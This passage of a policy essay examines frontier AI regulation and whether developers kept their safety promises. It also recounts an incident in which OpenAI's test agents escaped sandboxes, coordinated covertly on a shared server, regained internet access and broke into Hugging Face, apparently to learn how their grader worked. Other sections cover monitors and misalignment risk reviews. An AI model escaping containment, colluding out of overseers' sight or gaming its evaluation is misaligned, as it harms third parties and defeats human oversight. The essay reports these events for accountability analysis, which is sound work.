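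In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang led an industry letter defending open weights. The largest AI companies except Anthropic signed it, according to Nichols (2026) in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*. Dries Buytaert (2026), who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* that more than 230 companies and organisations eventually joined, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied wanting a ban. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that sufficiently capable models should undergo compulsory safety testing whether open or hosted.

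The best reply to the argument from benefits is that few of those benefits require a developer to publish its most capable model immediately. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer hosted or otherwise limited access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, a model that surpasses the best hosted models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

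Delaying the release of weights hurts outside users, especially when models improve quickly. If a model stays competitive for a year and the developer offers only hosted access for the first six months, outside users have the weights for half of that year. But the developer can give vetted researchers the weights earlier, and users who want independence still get a copy in the end that nobody can switch off. A permanent ban would do much more harm, because anyone who needed the most capable models would have to rent them from a few companies.

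The benefits of open weights are also smaller than supporters sometimes suggest. Researchers usually need the training data as well to trace a model's biases to their source or check whether the model was trained on the test questions. Releasing weights makes it easier to compete in selling applications, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it reduces market concentration among chip makers and computing providers.

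### Who can afford the rules

A safety rule can protect large companies because they can spread its cost over more business. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices for rented computing power. A $1 million audit would add 17% to that bill, but only 0.25% to the cost of a $400 million model. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) makes a similar point about certification, for which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams.

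Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on which companies have to start from scratch. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS and colleagues wrote for the European Commission, estimated that a company needing a new quality-management system under the draft AI Act would pay €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for upkeep. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to estimate that a small business deploying one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had a quality-management system and that most AI products would not count as high-risk.

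Those figures are for products such as recruitment software, so they give only a rough idea of what frontier rules would cost. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* warns that even monitoring could be expensive, especially for smaller companies, but offers no figure.

Gomez applied the capture argument to the leading laboratories' proposals a day after Amodei asked for government help in pacing AI development. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, an arrangement Gomez calls a cartel. He recalls that in 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria by which others could qualify. There were still only three twenty-five years later. He also cites European carmakers, who obtained an exemption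 from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were so complex that they needed to control who sold and serviced them. The Trump administration similarly called the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, but he worries that the companies would face too little control. He argues that banks tolerate resident supervisors because the law requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines, whereas embedded evaluators at an AI company would depend on the company's goodwill. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators paid a fraction of that would soon apply to work there, but if the industry matched the salary, it would be paying its own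 inspectors. Karpf wants the government to set the terms, and cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already enforce the law more aggressively.

Gomez and Karpf object to the same proposals for nearly opposite reasons. Exempting smaller developers would address much of Gomez's complaint but none of Karpf's. A well-funded public inspectorate would reassure Karpf, but it could still burden Cohere.

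The companies' behaviour also fits the capture theory imperfectly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company that expected audits to keep out its rivals would have little reason to fight them, though it might still prefer a national rule it had helped write. A cartel would also need its members to agree. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, considers that improbable because technology executives are so competitive and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one.

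Lawmakers can design the rules to reduce the danger of capture. They can exempt small developers, pay for evaluations from public funds, and publish the criteria for becoming an evaluator, which the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do for rating agencies. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random so that a company cannot choose a lenient one. Random assignment would answer part of Karpf's objection, but the difference in pay would remain.

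### Responsibility where the control lies

Buytaert argues that the debate focuses too much on the moment of release. A model can write a command that deletes a database, but the command does nothing unless somebody has connected the model to the database and given it permission. He would therefore divide the duties among the people who make these decisions.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
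|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and the decision to release | Adequate tests and a responsible release |
| Distributor, such as Hugging Face | The files it hosts | Showing where a model came from and checking that its files are intact |
| Product builder | The data and tools that the model can reach | Limits on permissions, human approval and records of what the system does |
| User | The purpose of each use | Deliberate misuse |

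Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He now thinks cars are a better comparison, because a drug has specific intended uses while a general-purpose model has countless ones. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and a bar can lose its licence for breaking the rules on serving alcohol, so officials don't have to predict every journey before a car goes on sale.

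Buytaert would still let a government block a release, but only with clear evidence that the release would make a catastrophe much easier to cause than it is with existing models and tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By a catastrophe he means mass casualties or comparable harm to society, which excludes ordinary fraud. The second condition rules out a ban that would just send users to another country's models. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

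Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block models, but it also drafted a narrow test. According to Politico, its bill would let the government act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. Merchant (2026) quotes that report in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* and calls the bill "remarkably self-serving". The bill and Buytaert's test both reserve blocking for extreme harm. The main difference is that Buytaert also requires the government to prove that a ban would work.

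The layered scheme is weakest against a determined attacker who both builds the product and uses it. Such a person will not limit the model's permissions or keep honest records, and the law may never reach them. Distributors can do little once copies exist. *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) describes GPT-4chan, a model trained to produce hate speech. Hugging Face removed it only after more than 1,500 downloads, and it remained available elsewhere. Harris therefore wants the law to hold developers liable for misuse they could reasonably foresee and to let regulators block models that fail tests, with no exemption for open weights.

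Harris's position fits Buytaert's principle better than it first appears. The developer controls the decision to publish, and Buytaert agrees that this could be anyone's last moment of meaningful control. They disagree about what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose officials see a 30% chance that a model would enable an attack killing 10,000 people. Under Buytaert's test, the developer could still publish, with an expected death toll of 3,000. But if officials blocked every model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, seven out of ten blocked models would be harmless.

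A temporary hold on release is sensible because officials can lift it later but cannot recall the weights once they are out. During the hold, the model is available only through the developer's servers, and evaluators can look for the evidence Buytaert asks for. But the hold needs a firm end date, or it could become a ban that no official had to justify.

### Approval and compute thresholds

The largest companies disagree with one another about prior approval. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the published positions of five of them.

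| Company | Position on control before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency should test frontier models and be able to block a release |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A regulator should license models for deployment and data centres for training |
| Google | Developers should certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision |
| OpenAI | A federal centre should test models; no stated position on whether it could stop a release |
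| Meta | No review before release, but companies should share partly trained models and technical staff with the government |

Even Meta, which objects to prior review, accepts a role for government during training. Google would accept a duty to certify its models but not a general power for officials to refuse them. A developer could, without contradiction, support incident reports, audits and liability while opposing any form of approval.

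Compute thresholds also raise the question of which models a rule should cover. NTIA warned that any numerical limit may become outdated as methods improve. It pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion, on several benchmarks. A law that set its limit between those two sizes would have covered only the weaker model.

That example is a weaker objection to a threshold based on training compute, which would have treated the two models almost alike. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion, so by this estimate training took about 7 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 8 × 10²³ for the larger.

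Specialised models are a harder problem. NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights, and that a personal computer can run a model that makes fake videos. Harris suggested a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But he suggested that a training cost above $100,000 could also be enough by itself to classify a model as higher risk. Llama 2 cost about 60 times that much to train, and a limit that low would burden many of the small developers that the capture argument is meant to protect.

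NTIA itself accepted compute as a first step in finding models that deserve scrutiny. Under a rule that uses compute this way, developers above a threshold must run tests, and any restriction depends on the results. Someone who opposes limits on training could accept such a rule, since it would let developers train models of any size.

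## Whether developers have kept their public promises

The promises developers have made since 2023 are a partial test of whether they keep their word when no law requires it, but outsiders can see only some of what they do.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The most systematic evidence concerns the eight commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they checked whether outside experts had tried to make a company's models misbehave, and whether only staff who needed the model weights could access them. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently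 scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average | What lies behind the figure |
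|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies with no such models got full marks; the eight that make them averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority |
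| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Testing by red teams | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the pledge lists |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
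| Securing the weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last row needs a correction, or at least a second figure. Wang and colleagues report 17% in their summary, with eleven companies scoring zero, but 23% in their detailed table, with ten scoring zero. The figures differ because the data-analysis company Palantir receives credit for all three indicators in the table. Weight security ranks last with either figure.

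A score of zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had done what it promised, not that they found a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Still, at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could say more without much danger.

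Secrecy is a weaker excuse when a company has promised to publish. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were credited with safety evaluations, and that low number looks bad. But a breach is still hard to prove, because the promise didn't cover every model. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than the frontier of the time, and the September text to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that released no such model owed no report. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024, and some of those models may have fallen outside the promise.

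Vague wording also made some points easy to earn. The companies committed to "protecting children" without saying what would count as enough. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies sometimes judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but never specified that its programme covered its AI systems. The 53% average may be too low, because companies did things they never disclosed, or too high, because the researchers gave credit for modest steps.

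### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promises of May 2024 are easier to check, because the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each of the sixteen companies to produce a document by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Just after that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

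xAI did publish something on time, but the document consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August 2025, six months late, as Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, recounts for the same watchdog.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's December 2025 comparison, covers twelve frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two from Nvidia and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Six of the original signatories were still missing from it, ten months after the deadline: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Some of these companies may have had no frontier model to write about, but the promised deadline had no exception for that.

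The twelve documents also vary a great deal in what they contain.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
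| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A company could therefore publish a framework and leave out the parts most likely to stop a release. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, which are sensible concerns for a company that sells to businesses. But the Seoul signatories had agreed to say which severe risks they would find intolerable, which is hard to do without a threshold. The count also predates changes by several companies that weakened their conditions for halting development.

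### Late and disputed safety reports

Timing matters for promises about a particular model, because a safety report is most useful before people start relying on the model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Politico reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

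Gallagher describes three later disputes in which a company's own framework seemed to require more than the company did.

OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability. Under its framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work by themselves for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text.

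Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In the same month, the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is plausible but not proved.

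xAI's case is the clearest because its framework set a numerical limit. The company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week after publishing that rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time.

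The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases provide little evidence of how often companies keep their promises. But the disputed promises shared a weakness, because in each case the company interpreted its own rule after it had a product ready, and no independent body could overrule it before release.

Public documents can also omit a failure entirely. Anthropic has used filters since May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that the filters had not run on its contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the disclosure, which most coverage of the report had overlooked. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But a researcher scoring public evidence in 2025 would have found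 a detailed description of the filters and had no reason to doubt that they covered everyone.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They drew on public material up to 3 June and on the companies' survey responses. Each expert judged the companies against an absolute standard rather than against one another, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. The table shows the published grades overall and for four of the six areas.

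| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.AI | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D- |
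| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" refers to a company's plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+ after the company published a more detailed framework.

These grades depend on the judgement of a small panel chosen by an institute that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the experts disagreed. It would be a mistake to read much into the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the gap between Anthropic, which scored 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, and Mistral, which scored 0.33, is too large to be explained by differences in the graders' judgement.

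Companies can receive an F for different reasons. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but, according to the reviewers, still had no full safety framework two years later. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies that signed, so its F reflects weak safeguards rather than a broken Seoul commitment.

The reviewers also found some promises loose enough that they would be hard to break. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, so the company could release a model against the group's advice without violating its framework. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Several frameworks lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on another finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta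 had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. A company that has weakened a pledge can keep the new version while doing less than it originally promised.

### A low risk, but for what reason

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered its models up to 15 July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or on training that makes the models behave well.

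The reason a model is considered safe determines how long that conclusion will last. If monitors would catch the model misbehaving, a somewhat more capable successor may be safe too, provided the monitors still work, but if the model is safe only because it can't yet do catastrophic harm, the next one needs a new argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had already relied partly on limited capabilities a year earlier. Models have improved a great deal since then.

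Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's new report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. None of this is a broken promise. Anthropic assessed the risk, published a report and let outsiders criticise it, which is more than most of its competitors have done. But the outsiders were reassured mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous.

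The review also had limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their effort as relatively lightweight, and had to accept that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much better access for a second assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's framework treats such acceleration as a danger and sets an early-warning threshold for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. This tests a promise more directly than the October review did, because a threshold is supposed to trigger action, and Anthropic and a well-informed outsider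 could not agree on whether the models had reached it.

Readers cannot judge that disagreement for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable commercial concern and perhaps a reasonable safety concern. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but the public still has to trust its judgement on evidence that, by METR's own account, has several plausible interpretations.

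Outside review can nonetheless change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, then issued an updated review in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text. A reviewer can do this only when the company has made a claim specific enough to criticise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that most claims about losing control of AI are not yet that specific. Companies do not make standardised statements that an auditor could verify or refute, and good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra therefore thinks that the science does not yet justify the current enthusiasm for "verifying" and "auditing".

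### What companies would have done anyway

All of this evidence describes what companies did after making a promise. It does not establish what the promise achieved, because no audit so far can show what the companies would have done without it. For instance, every White House signatory described its models' capabilities, but a company has to do that to sell a product.

The same doubt applies to the pattern of scores. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September, although both groups had more than fifteen months to act. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies 41%. Early signing and membership may have improved the companies' conduct, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Economists studying the chemical industry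 could compare members of its voluntary programme with similar plants outside it, but nearly every leading American AI developer signed the White House pledge, and xAI, the main exception, differs from the others in too many ways to serve as a control group.

The Seoul deadline offers slightly better evidence. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and by December 2025 there were twelve. xAI published a placeholder draft in the month of the deadline and seems unlikely to have written one otherwise. The promise probably made some companies produce a framework sooner. But new laws in California and the European Union were approaching during 2025, which gave the later publishers another reason to produce one. A published framework is also only a step towards a safer model, and the number of frameworks does not show whether any of them changed a release decision.

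A promise might even have made matters worse if it persuaded officials that a law was unnecessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment on what they did to fulfil it, partly so that outsiders can see what changed. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches each of its commitments to its actions, but readers could tell what a commitment changed only if such a page also recorded what the company was doing beforehand. The six companies in the 2026 White House accord could provide that information in the roadmaps they are due to announce by 31 December, by stating which of the promised controls they were already running before they signed.

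## What developers did when safety conflicted with speed

A safety promise is easy for a company to keep until keeping it would delay a product or let a rival get ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced several such conflicts since 2024, and in some of them the company's statements or internal emails give a reason for what it did. It is harder to tell whether competition caused the decision. A company may loosen a rule because it was badly written, or hold back a model it could not have sold widely anyway.

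### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI planned for this conflict in its Preparedness Framework, which since April 2025 has allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. The rationale is sensible, since withholding a dangerous model protects few people once a similar one is on sale, but the least careful rival can trigger the clause. If each of eight rivals independently has a 10% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, there is a 57% chance that at least one will.

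Anthropic gave up more. From 2023, its framework committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, whatever other companies were doing. In February 2026 it adopted the narrower pledge to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody while competitors carried on. The company also argued that tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no single company could achieve the strongest protections without government help.

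Kaplan named Anthropic's competitors as a reason for the change, which is direct evidence that competition weakened the pledge. The other two arguments might have justified new thresholds or a slower timetable for security, but they do not explain why the pledge should depend on Anthropic's lead.

At about the same time, Anthropic resisted pressure from the US Defense Department, refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reports that the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Anthropic therefore accepted an immediate loss to keep one principle while loosening another that could have made it fall behind its competitors. The refusal also impressed consumers, who sent Claude to the top of Apple's download charts within days, whereas they would have been less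 likely to notice a pause in training.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling broad regulation for years. If he is right, competition only partly explains the February decision, because the companies helped prevent rules that would have bound their rivals too.

Anthropic lost some trust over the change. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI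 to develop faster. Their objection shows how outsiders saw the decision, but adds no evidence about its cause beyond what Kaplan had already said.

### Less time for testing

Complaints that OpenAI put launch dates ahead of safety checks predate both policy changes. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a "deployment safety board" to review new models for major risks before release. NZ Herald reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company's safety procedures, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

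In 2024, OpenAI compressed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. An insider said "We basically failed at the process," which Futurism used as the title of its report. OpenAI denied cutting corners. It had promised the White House that it would test its models before release, and a White House spokeswoman said the president expected companies to meet such commitments, as Sun Journal reported. But the pledge set no minimum time for testing, so OpenAI could shorten its tests without breaking it.

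In January 2025, after DeepSeek released an impressive model, Altman said he would bring some of OpenAI's releases forward, according to Fortune (2025). In April the *Financial Times* reported that testers were getting days to assess new OpenAI models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both accounts could be true, since automated tests can do in a day what once took a team weeks, but they mainly find the problems their designers thought to look for. Altman's remark is good evidence that competition brought releases forward, but weaker evidence that it made the tests worse.

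### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-documented conflict between safety and speed ended in an attack on another company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that acts by itself using software tools) a flawed program to attack, and the agent must retrieve hidden data as proof of success. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents could install software from a shared internal server.

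The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the company's technical report.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left notes for one another on the shared server, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team noticed both in late May |
| 26–27 June | During ExploitGym tests, gained administrator access to the server | Staff traced an alert to the tests and advised that they need not stop |
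| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, blocked known routes and resumed testing two days later |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, regained internet access and found 14 exposed Hugging Face passwords or keys | Did not detect the activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 13–21 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research network | Received an alert on 19 July, made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

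Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided the work and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A few agents refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

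Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required data without doing the work, but they believed that the grading program would check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on the search for solutions. OpenAI's grader did not check how the agents had obtained the data, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

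Hugging Face suffered most of the damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used some Hugging Face users' accounts, took over software that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and stored stolen material in a customer's account at another, unnamed company. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research network but found no effect on its customers' data. Amodei described the economic damage as minimal, but feared that a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

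### What part haste played

OpenAI already had a safeguard that might have stopped the attack. It was using AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not that of the models in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had already improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

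The company says it reduced safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full abilities. This is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks hacking, but it does not explain the missing monitors, because a company can monitor a model without lowering its score.

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times reported the emails on 29 September, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security procedures followed, according to the passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

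This exchange comes closer than any other evidence on OpenAI's conduct to showing that commercial pressure led the company to skip a safeguard. The employees asked for better monitoring, the executives cited a release date, and monitoring was missing when the agents escaped. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and had slowed some of its development, according to a Chinese summary of the same report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

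Even so, a release deadline is only part of the explanation. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch depended on it, although GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same tests. The agents also exploited unknown flaws and cooperated in ways nobody had planned for. The warning signs in late May and June did not alert the leaders responsible for incident response to the message board or its importance. A company with no competitors could have made that mistake. Haste probably contributed, because pressure to finish tests can leave shared systems unmonitored for every model that uses them, but nobody has shown that OpenAI would have added the monitors given more time.

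METR's investigation cannot settle the question. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first escapes in May, and excluded the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

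It is also unclear whether OpenAI broke a promise. Soon after the attack, safety experts suggested that the company might already have crossed its own red lines (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development for models at its highest danger level. If the research model had reached that level, the missing monitors may have been a breach. If not, the framework lacked a rule where the company most needed one.

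After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. OpenAI slowed down once the danger was public, which is weaker evidence of restraint than if it had acted on the emails.

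### Harm before release

A rule that applies only at release might not have covered this incident, because OpenAI did not plan to release the research model behind it. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that even Europe's rules may not cover it.

The test also created the danger. A law that requires more testing before release would lead to more such runs, so it would also need to set conditions for them, such as strong isolation, live monitoring and a named person with authority to stop a run. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible and might have led to a different decision on 27 June, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and can abandon it when facing another deadline.

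### Holding back a finished model

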